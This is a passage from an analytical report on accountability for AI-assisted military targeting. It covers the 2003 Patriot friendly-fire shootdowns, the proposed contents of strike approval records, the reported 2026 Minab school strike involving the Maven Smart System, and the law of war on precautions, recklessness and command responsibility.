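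### Patriot crews that trusted the machine

Official inquiries have looked more closely at an older case, in which people monitored an automated weapon. Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects and classifies incoming objects and can fire by itself if its crew lets it. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile.

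The crew had about a minute to decide. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system". Their training taught them to recognise general types of threat, but not false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry also found that the battery had no link to its headquarters, which would have given it a fuller picture, and that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed.

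Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts that a superior had ordered the battery to bring its launchers to a ready state. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired without a separate order. An approval record for that shot would contain a command from a person who had not decided to attack anything.

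In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It found that crews operated the system in a largely automatic way and had learned to trust its software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, so even a very rare identification error was likely to affect one of them eventually. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

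Both inquiries traced much of the crews' trust to training and operating procedures, which the crews had not chosen. Yet Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review for some supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks, and a new system with Patriot's role could qualify for this exemption. The directive's general requirements for testing, training and clear controls would still apply.

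### What an approval record would have to contain

A record that a named commander approved a strike at a certain time proves little more than GitHub's log of a code review does. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes traceability, which means being able to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. An investigator needs evidence that connects the two. A useful record for the clinic might contain these entries.

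| What to record | Invented entry for the clinic | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation | Software version; building ranked first; confidence 0.94 | What the software contributed |
| The age of the evidence | Depot record last confirmed three years ago | Whether the commander could see that the data was old |
| Checks outside the software | None | Whether anyone had looked at the building itself |
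| The analyst's own view, written before seeing the score | "Probably a depot; need a recent photograph" | Whether the analyst deferred to the software |
| Objections and replies | Lawyer asked for a photograph; commander refused | What the commander knew about the risk |
| Time and workload | Three minutes; forty-first file of the shift | Whether careful review was possible |
| The exact decision | Commander authorised one strike on this building | What the commander agreed to |

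Military writers have proposed several of these entries. Under one of The Cove's draft procedures, an operator would state the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each aloud before authorising a strike. A legal adviser would ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. Wondrasek describes a proposal by Eli Talbert to hide the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment, and to require a one-sentence reason. An analyst who sees a score of 0.94 first may write a reason that only repeats what the score implies.

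The entries can also change who is responsible. If the commander refused to wait for a photograph, she knew about the doubt and went ahead, which is closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake. If there was no such exchange and she had three minutes to review the file after forty others, that suggests the air force gave her a task nobody could do well. If the file displayed the record's age and she had ample time, she may be at fault for carelessness.

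More paperwork can become another routine, and an officer with 90 seconds will tick whatever boxes appear. The software should automatically log which images a person opened and for how long, so that people only have to write down what it can't capture, such as their reasons and doubts. Someone outside the chain of command must also be able to read the record. Otherwise the air force would judge its own conduct from records that it alone controls, as the Post Office did with Horizon. Responsible Statecraft calls for independent investigators with binding powers of access, modelled on international aviation rules.

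## What went wrong in the Minab school strike, and who has answered for it?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. Just Security reported that no single American attack had killed as many civilians since 1991. The US military holds nearly all the records of how it chose the target and has not published its investigation, so most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

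A UN fact-finding mission on Iran put the death toll at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. The UN's news service, reprinted in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), reports about 120 children killed, while Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports at least 123. Early estimates of the total were higher, with Just Security giving at least 165 in March and Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, giving 175 to 180.

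### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and US databases had listed the whole compound as a military site for years. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 a wall separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

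Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that at least one American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and written remarks about them. But the analyst entered the remarks in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so according to Torpey they never reached the people who prepared the strike.

The compound had probably been on a target list that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has built up over decades. This is inferred from usual practice, which former military officials describe in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). In the last day or two before an attack, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Nobody has established whether anyone requested one for Minab. A reviewer who had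 only the old file would have had little reason to ask, even though the comparison was the check most likely to expose the error.

Staff loaded the compound into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software. The system recommended it as a target for the first day, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg. They said the software had cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, and the officials said this pace left less time to confirm each one. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the Minab file. Haste could explain why the last checks didn't correct the compound's record, but not why the record had been wrong for about nine years.

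The Pentagon once employed people to look for civilians near targets. A strategy it launched in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended that programme in 2025. Across the Pentagon, staff working to reduce civilian harm fell by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) also describes the cut to Central Command's team, from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

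At 15 minutes per target, long enough to look at a current map and a recent image, such a team would have needed 250 hours to check 1,000 targets. Ten people could have done that in about three working days. Since the school was on a public map, a check this brief would have had a good chance of finding it.

The missiles hit the building planners had aimed them at, so the error lay in the choice of target. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the UN mission's finding that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". The mission placed the attack between 10:30 and 11:30 on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran, and counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. One missile struck the school's lower floor, and shortly afterwards another struck the upper floor, where children had moved.

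### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage with AI. Google worked on it until more than 4,000 of its employees protested. Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software, supplies the present system. It combines satellite images, radar, human intelligence and other data in one program, where officers plan strikes by clicking and dragging. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it, according to Albergotti.

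Staff supplied Maven with the Minab compound under its old military label, and the software put it in the plan for the first day. In another case that Torpey mentions, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that hallucinated nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship, and US forces nearly boarded the ship. Checking the chatbot's answer against the intelligence files might have exposed that error, but the same check would have failed at Minab because the main file was wrong.

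In the first weeks after the strike, many people asked whether Claude had picked the school. A public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of the model kept attention on it. Baker objected that the targeting ran on Maven and that "nobody was arguing about Maven". His criticism was reasonable, since a language model that summarises documents is only one part of the system, but Claude could still have contributed. If it summarised the Minab file, it could have repeated the outdated label or left out the date of the last confirmation. No official has publicly said whether Claude was used on that file.

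### How the story changed between March and November

The New York Times reported on 11 March that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible for the strike and had used outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch (2026) responded the next day that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

A week later, Albergotti reported that humans were to blame, citing former military officials and unnamed people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. In this account, analysts overlooked "subtle changes" in satellite images and missed public information about the school. Albergotti added that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because software can compare far more images and documents than people can. But "subtle" understates how visible a football pitch and painted walls are, and the UN's news service called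 the school "clearly identifiable".

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) repeats the claim, but Press TV is an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in it. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) also lists ignored warnings among the causes that press reports attribute to US officials.

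Bloomberg's longest account appeared on 18 September and cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. They described three failures: bad intelligence, old satellite imagery and too much trust in Maven. Some users at Central Command had expected the software to flag stale or contradictory records, although it is unclear why. The table sorts the main claims by the evidence behind them.

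| Claim | Who made it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The school was separate from the base by 2017 | Bloomberg, using commercial satellite images | Physical evidence |
| US forces carried out the strike | UN mission; Central Command's commander, in guarded terms | Official |
| The school building was the aim point | UN mission | Official finding by an outside body |
| An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019 | Bloomberg, reporting on the Pentagon inquiry | Press report, unconfirmed by the Pentagon |
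| Maven recommended the site for the first day | Officials involved in the review | Anonymous |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag old records | Officials involved in the review | Anonymous |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | CNN, as relayed by Press TV | Press report, second-hand |
| A human made the final decision | Pentagon officials, speaking of strikes in general | Inferred for this strike |

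The last claim is the usual defence of AI-assisted targeting, yet no official has publicly named the person who approved this strike or described what that person checked. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since US procedure requires a commander's approval, but he was not speaking as a witness.

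### What each party says about its own part

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg's sources. But in March, President Trump told reporters that the strike "was done by Iran" and called Iran's munitions very inaccurate. He later told Fox News that he didn't think anyone would "ever be able to say what happened there". That is hard to reconcile with the officials' account that the inquiry's report had been almost finished for months.

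The Pentagon has said the incident remains under investigation and declined to comment on the UN mission's report, which found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians". That statement addresses deliberate killing, but the officials involved in the review had described a failure to find out who was in the building.

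Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest to an official admission. He testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. With that word, he conceded that an American strike matches the time and place, without saying who made the error or whether Central Command accepts responsibility for it.

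Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people who know its Pentagon contracts said the government remains mainly responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven. The terms of coding tools similarly make the customer responsible for checking. Palantir has a good point about the label, because a contractor can't inspect every building in an intelligence database. Its statement is a less convincing answer to the claim that users misunderstood the product. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, some with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, so the company was better placed than most vendors to learn what users expected of its software and to correct them.

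Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). It is plausible that he didn't know, because a model developer may have no access to the logs of a classified system that another company built. But it also means Anthropic can't explain what its model did, or learn from the case, unless the Pentagon or Palantir provides the records.

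Palantir points to the government's data as the cause, and Anthropic points to a human decision-maker. The government hasn't said which of its people created the data or made the decision.

### An almost finished report that nobody has published

The inquiry began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That month, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. They asked what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site, and whether the Pentagon planned to investigate the attack as a war crime. He had not answered publicly by September.

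By 19 June, the Pentagon's investigation was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not done so by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

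Some of the delay may have been justified. Investigators had to trace an error through years of classified records during a war, and a published report might expose intelligence sources. These reasons would justify redacting parts of the report, but they don't explain why the Pentagon has published no findings at all when anonymous officials have already described the main ones to the press.

Press accounts of the inquiry mention no dismissal, reprimand or prosecution, though the armed forces may have reprimanded someone privately. The US government did more after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three people. Planners had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency, and military databases still placed the embassy at its former site. An intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target, but the attack went ahead. Within a year, the CIA had dismissed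 one officer and reprimanded six others, and the government had publicly explained the error.

### What has changed in targeting

The government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but it has started to correct its procedures. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have together made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already detected some anomalies. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its rules for updating planned targets before a strike, according to The Yeshiva World.

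These changes address part of what went wrong. Public maps and websites provide information from outside the military's database, which a reviewer of the Minab file needed. But Maven can't correct the authoritative databases by itself, so if an analyst dismisses a flag or nobody acts on it, the wrong label stays there for the next planner to use. The reported changes also don't include rebuilding the civilian-harm teams. Software can examine 1,000 files much faster than one remaining specialist, but the specialist's job also includes objecting to a strike, and an officer can ignore a software flag more easily than a colleague who objects in a meeting.

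The new functions also create a risk, because some users who trusted Maven to find stale records when it didn't do this may trust it even more now that it finds some. Central Command could plant outdated records among its practice targets and measure how many the software flags and how many of the rest people catch. Without such a measurement, nobody can say how much safer the changes have made the process.

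### Were humans or the software to blame?

One argument for blaming humans is that the error originated with them. People labeled the site, failed to update the label, kept the analyst's remarks in a separate system and cut most of the staff who might have looked for civilians. The Belgrade bombing shows that a military without a system like Maven can make a similar mistake. Planners working by hand from the same database could well have put the school on the same list.

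Bloomberg's sources don't deny any of this, but they say users relied on the software for a check it didn't perform. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If Maven flagged nine of them and raised no false alarms, only one of the 991 unflagged records would be wrong, and a busy officer might reasonably accept an unflagged record without checking it. But if Maven flags none, an unflagged record has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, about ten times what an officer who assumes Maven is checking would expect. These numbers are invented, but they show how software can make an existing error more dangerous without adding a new one, because people stop checking for errors when they think the software does it.

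The March argument that AI would probably have avoided the error also supports this criticism. If a computer could have compared the images and found the school, someone decided that it would do so only on request. Palantir added automatic checks within months of the deaths, so they were probably feasible before the strike. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published the contracts and discussions needed to judge whether Palantir should have offered the checks earlier or the Pentagon should have asked for them.

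The September account deserves more weight than the March one because its sources were involved in a review that included interviews with the people concerned. Albergotti's sources spoke in the third week, and some were explaining how targeting normally works. But the later sources had interests of their own. An officer who says "I thought the system would flag it" admits to a mistake but not to ignoring a danger, which is much safer if charges are possible. Officials may also prefer to blame a contractor's product rather than their own decision to cut staff. And if CNN's report is right, at least some commanders had seen warnings about old data, so the lack of a warning from Maven could not have misled them.

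On present evidence, the Pentagon, as the user of the software, is mainly responsible. It maintained the database, reduced the staff, set the pace of the attack and decided how much its officers should rely on Maven. The software probably contributed by making an unchecked record look like a checked one, but this depends on what users believed and who led them to believe it. Their training and Maven's log of who opened the Minab file and what they saw could confirm or refute much of this account.

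## When is a commander or operator criminally responsible for a mistaken strike?

If Maven's log showed that an officer read a warning about the Minab file and approved the strike anyway, that officer might be guilty of a crime. Perhaps nobody is guilty if everyone honestly mistook the school for part of the naval base. The United States could have broken the law of war in either case, because not every violation is a war crime. In *The Iranian School Strike*, Rona (2026) gives the example of a camp that confiscates a prisoner of war's violin, which breaks the Third Geneva Convention, though no war crimes law seems to punish it.

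A violation of the laws of war is a war crime only if it is serious and someone commits it with a guilty state of mind. To convict a person, a court needs proof of what that person knew or intended, or proof that they were in command of those who committed the crime and failed to stop them.

### What an attacker has to check

The main rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts that the duty to take precautions is customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

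Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack only military objectives. Article 52 of the Protocol defines these as objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The hypothetical arms depot stopped meeting that definition when it became a clinic, regardless of how the air force's database listed it. If there is doubt about a building that civilians normally use, such as a school, the attacker must presume it is civilian.

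Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires people who plan or approve an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A Patriot crew with one minute can do very little, while a planning staff with several weeks can get a new photograph of the target.

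Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake violates the principle of distinction. According to Just Security, the rule is objective, so an attack on a working school violates it on its face, although the United States excuses a reasonable belief held in good faith. Rona doubts that a good-faith mistake violates the rule. Lawyers disagree much less about the duty to take precautions, which Rona thinks the Minab attack "almost certainly" violated.

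Boothby (2026), a retired British air force lawyer, adds in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that investigators must judge planners on the information they had, without hindsight. But planners must also gather the information that is reasonably available, so they can't benefit from having collected too little. Boothby notes that a long military build-up gave them every opportunity to choose the first day's targets with care. He also thinks Iran clearly broke its own duty to protect civilians by placing a school so close to a base. Even if he is right, an attacker's duties under the Protocol still apply when the enemy neglects its own.

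The duty to verify also covers the use of software. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that it applies throughout the targeting process, including when a program classifies a building. Marta Bo, a researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), thinks configuring such a program to rely on outdated data would itself violate the duty. An armed force that claims no check was feasible at the speed of an AI-assisted campaign still chose that speed, and could have checked a fixed building weeks earlier.

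### Does recklessness make a mistake a war crime?

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a high standard for the mental element of a crime. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless the treaty provides otherwise. The person must mean to do the act, and must either want the result or be aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read that phrase as requiring near certainty.

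The Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. An officer who sincerely believes that a clinic is a depot does not commit this crime by attacking it, even if the belief is careless. The Statute also does not punish a failure to take precautions. Rona, who worked on the document that defines the elements of the Statute's crimes, recalls that the drafters deliberately left this out because they thought the standard was too vague for criminal punishment.

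Under customary law, recklessness may be enough for criminal responsibility. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the International Committee of the Red Cross has long read that word to include recklessness as well as intent. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, find considerable support for this reading in the case law. Their leading example is the 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that attacking civilians recklessly counts as wilful, but doing so negligently does not.

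The case law is inconsistent. In another case, the same tribunal refused to accept recklessness as enough for murder. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes*, accepts that recklessness can be enough for a war crime, but only under specific, limited conditions. The Galić case is also a poor comparison for a targeting error, because Galić's forces knew that civilians lived in the city they were shelling.

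The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is closer to the Minab strike. A committee set up by the tribunal's prosecutor reviewed NATO's air campaign and accepted that recklessness would be enough for the crime of unlawful attack. It still advised against a case over the embassy, because the aircrew had been given the wrong target and senior leaders had received wrong information from another agency. At Minab, too, an intelligence agency supplied the label and a separate command planned the strike. Even under a recklessness standard, nobody can be convicted if each person in the chain reasonably trusted the one before.

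American military lawyers generally use a narrower definition of "willfully", taking it to mean deliberately, according to *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026). The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the US armed forces, also lists no specific war crimes, so prosecutors have to charge ordinary offences such as murder or manslaughter. Even Cox, who is generally sceptical that mistaken strikes are unlawful, thinks those offences are poorly suited to targeting decisions.

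### Command responsibility from Yamashita to Bemba

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control, even if they did not order or want those crimes.

The modern doctrine of command responsibility begins with the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops murdered and raped thousands of civilians. American prosecutors charged him with failing to control them and did not have to show that he had ordered the crimes. He answered that he had not known about the crimes and that American attacks had cut his communications. A US military commission convicted him in December 1945, the Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the army hanged him in February 1946. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that the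 United States was punishing Yamashita for commanding poorly after its own attacks had wrecked his ability to command.

The commission never made clear what Yamashita had known, so his case can be read as imposing something close to strict liability. In a 1948 trial of German generals, American judges at Nuremberg retreated from that standard and required personal neglect so serious that it amounted to accepting the crimes.

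Additional Protocol I put the doctrine of command responsibility into a treaty in 1977. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent and report violations and teach their troops the rules. Under Article 86, superiors can be punished for a subordinate's violation if they failed to take all feasible measures against it when they knew of it, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen. A commander who never received such information is therefore not liable under Article 86.

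Article 28 of the Rome Statute goes further for military commanders and people who act as military commanders in practice. It has a separate test for other superiors, mostly civilians, that is harder for prosecutors to meet.

| Element | Military commander | Civilian superior |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Effective command or authority over the forces | Effective authority over the subordinates, whose crimes concerned activities under the superior's responsibility and control |
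| Underlying crime | The forces committed a crime listed in the Statute | The subordinates committed a crime listed in the Statute |
| Link | The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly | The crime resulted from the superior's failure to control the subordinates properly |
| Knowledge | Knew, or "should have known" in the circumstances, about the crimes | Knew, or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated the crimes |
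| Failure to act | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes, or to refer them for investigation | The same |

A general who leaves a report of killings unread may be guilty because he should have known what it said, while a civilian minister who does the same has probably not consciously disregarded anything. Just Security applies the civilian "consciously disregarded" test to commanders at Minab, which makes a case against them look harder than it would be under the actual text.

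American law is inconsistent about whether commanders must have actually known about their subordinates' crimes to be held responsible for them. Congress wrote a "should have known" test into the statute for trying foreign terrorism suspects before military commissions, but the military code for American forces has no equivalent. In 1971, at the trial of Captain Ernest Medina over the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the judge told the jury that command responsibility required actual knowledge, and the jury acquitted Medina.

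The ICC's main ruling on what a commander must do concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who led a private army. In 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic, where they killed, raped and looted. The court convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years. Two years later its appeal judges acquitted him three to two, mainly because the majority found that the trial judges had misjudged the measures he took. He had set up an inquiry, put some soldiers on trial and written to a UN representative. The majority held that a commander need not take every possible measure and may weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks. It also held that judges must consider practical limits, such as the difficulty of investigating troops in a foreign country.

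The ruling protects commanders who make a real but incomplete effort, but offers little help to those who do nothing. Critics worry that it also protects commanders who make only a token effort, since a commander can nearly always point to some inquiry.

### Why the doctrine fits AI badly

Command responsibility requires a crime by someone under the commander, and a machine can't commit one because it can't form a guilty intention. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about cyber weapons, identifies a second difficulty. A commander authorises a system before it acts, and it may then act so fast that nothing warns the commander before the harm.

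Decision-support systems leave humans in the decision chain, but that may not help a prosecutor. The analyst who nominated the clinic and the lawyer who reviewed the file both believed it was a depot. If neither committed a war crime, the commander failed to prevent a mistake rather than a crime. Command responsibility would apply if the analyst had seen a red cross on the roof and kept quiet.

The commander also approved the strike herself, so a court could examine her guilt without relying on anyone else's crime. Suppose a staff officer had told her that 5 percent of the records in the software were out of date, and that about one in ten of those were for buildings that are now civilian. Her list has 1,000 targets, so about 50 records are out of date and about five of the buildings are civilian. Ten people could check the whole list in three days, and the attack is not urgent. She doesn't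 order a check, and the clinic is one of the five civilian buildings.

She has almost certainly broken the duty to take precautions. Whether she is criminally responsible depends on how the law treats a small risk for each target that adds up to near certainty across the list. Each building has a 0.5 percent chance of being civilian, but if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is civilian exceeds 99 percent.

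Some proposals would treat the software as the commander's subordinate. She would then easily meet the knowledge test for military commanders, because she should have known about the software's errors. But this would make her guilty for trusting a program when she would be innocent for trusting a lieutenant who made the same honest errors at the same rate. It is hard to see why the law should punish her more for the software's mistakes.

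Another proposal is to treat someone who knows a tool's error rate as knowing what it will do. Malik and colleagues warn that precedent is against this. In its 2004 appeal judgment on the Croatian commander Tihomir Blaškić, the Yugoslav tribunal rejected negligence as a basis for command responsibility and held that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough for guilt. The broader wording of Article 28 of the Rome Statute leaves some room for the argument, but still requires an underlying crime.

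A prosecutor could point to the whole list instead of the low risk for each building, but the same argument would apply to careful commanders. The commander in this example was practically certain that the list contained civilian buildings, which seems close to the knowledge Article 30 requires. A commander who had checked every record twice would also expect a few errors in a long enough campaign. If near certainty of some error were sufficient, anyone who ran a large air war would be a war criminal. The commander in this example differs from a careful one because she refused an easy check that would have found most of the errors.

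Recklessness reflects that difference better than the other tests, because a court would ask whether she saw the risk and had a good reason to take it. The same 5 percent might be tolerable if missiles were about to be launched from the sites on her list, but not if she had three days to spare. However, the ICC's general rule and American military practice don't accept recklessness as enough for criminal responsibility, and a defence lawyer would argue that half a percent is too small a risk to count.

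Lawmakers could also make it a crime to fail to check, regardless of what the missile hit. The offence would not require a crime by a subordinate or intent to harm civilians. The drafters of the Rome Statute thought the duty was too vague to support such an offence, but a narrower rule could make it a crime to ignore a reported fault in a targeting system without recording a reason. The commander could comply by ordering a check of the 200 targets nearest to homes, and the Bemba case suggests that judges might also accept a partial check like this under existing doctrine.

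Hathaway and Khan doubt that more prosecutions would reduce errors caused by faulty systems, and would rather press states to correct those systems. This is sensible where no individual knew of the fault. It is less persuasive for the hypothetical commander, who knew of it, could have had it checked and chose not to.

### Was Minab a war crime?

The UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that US forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). American officials did not reply to the mission's requests for information and meetings.

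*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding that the United States acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness", and that its failure to identify the school was "beyond mere negligence". Anzalone's summary, that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", is easy to misread. The planners meant to hit the building, but in the quoted findings the mission doesn't say they knew it was a school.

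A precision missile that hits its aim point can still be an indiscriminate attack, because the legal term also covers attacks that aren't directed at a specific military objective, and there was none inside the school. Rona notes that the charge normally applies to attackers who are indifferent to what they hit. The Rome Statute doesn't list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime, so the finding has to rest on customary law.

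Just Security reached nearly the opposite conclusion in March. Applying Article 30, it thought a prosecution was unlikely to succeed because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. Even gross negligence would not be enough. The mission accepts recklessness as a guilty state of mind, while Just Security requires intent and knowledge, so they could disagree about the crime even if they agreed on every fact.

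Bo agrees with the mission about recklessness. She accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but says a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks the failure at Minab was so apparent that it would be hard to argue that the planners had not at least accepted the risk.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because the planners may never have looked at a recent image, where the painted walls were obvious. Missing an obvious sign is evidence of negligence, not recklessness. Officers who believed that Maven would flag old records may have seen no danger.

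Evidence that commanders were warned would be better. If CNN is right that senior commanders bypassed alerts about out-of-date intelligence, they knew of a risk. Before CNN's report, Just Security said that a case against commanders would need evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the school. A general alert about old data is not that specific, but it puts them in roughly the same position as the commander who heard that 5 percent of her records were stale.

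The interval between the missiles could also matter. Just Security asks whether anyone saw the result of the first before the later ones struck, or whether the navy had programmed them all in advance. If someone realised that the first missile had hit a school and could still have stopped the next but didn't, the next strike would no longer be a mistake on that person's part.

More than 100 international law experts based in the United States said in a statement, cited by Kumar, that the strike probably violated the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. The public evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion. The mission's finding concerns a state and uses a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial, where prosecutors would have to show what a named person knew. The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry may contain that information. According to Crust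 News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest.

### Who could prosecute, and for what

The ICC has no jurisdiction over Minab at present, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Rona thinks American law offers another route. The US War Crimes Act incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity, and he argues that a school can qualify. A defence lawyer would answer that this article omits education, which another article in the same rules names, and that courts should not stretch criminal statutes. A later administration could still bring charges, because the Act allows the death penalty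 when victims die and so no limitation period applies.

He considers policy-makers more exposed than the crews who launched the missiles. A sailor who fires at assigned coordinates is guilty only if he knows the order is unlawful or if it is manifestly unlawful, like an order to shoot prisoners. Hegseth has called for "maximum lethality" over "tepid legality" and cut the staff who looked for civilians. Prosecutors would still have to connect those decisions to this strike, and as a civilian, Hegseth might benefit from the stricter test in Article 28 if a court applied it.

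Just Security considers dereliction of duty a more realistic charge. Article 92 of the military code punishes service members who had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and wilfully or through neglect failed to perform it. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone meant to hit a school. The maximum sentence for negligent dereliction that causes death is 18 months' confinement.

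A dereliction charge under Article 92 requires a person whose job included the missing step. The analyst who noted changes at the site in 2019 had done part of the work. Someone else may have been responsible for entering those remarks in the main database, or the Pentagon may never have assigned anyone to do it. Many intelligence analysts are also civilians, whom Article 92 doesn't ordinarily cover. A junior officer could therefore be punished for failing to update a file, while the people who decided how much checking the campaign would allow are not charged.

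### What happened after Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates they had been given led to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that matched the description. They had taken off without the list of protected sites, which included the hospital. Before firing, they sent the building's coordinates to headquarters, where nobody checked them against the list.

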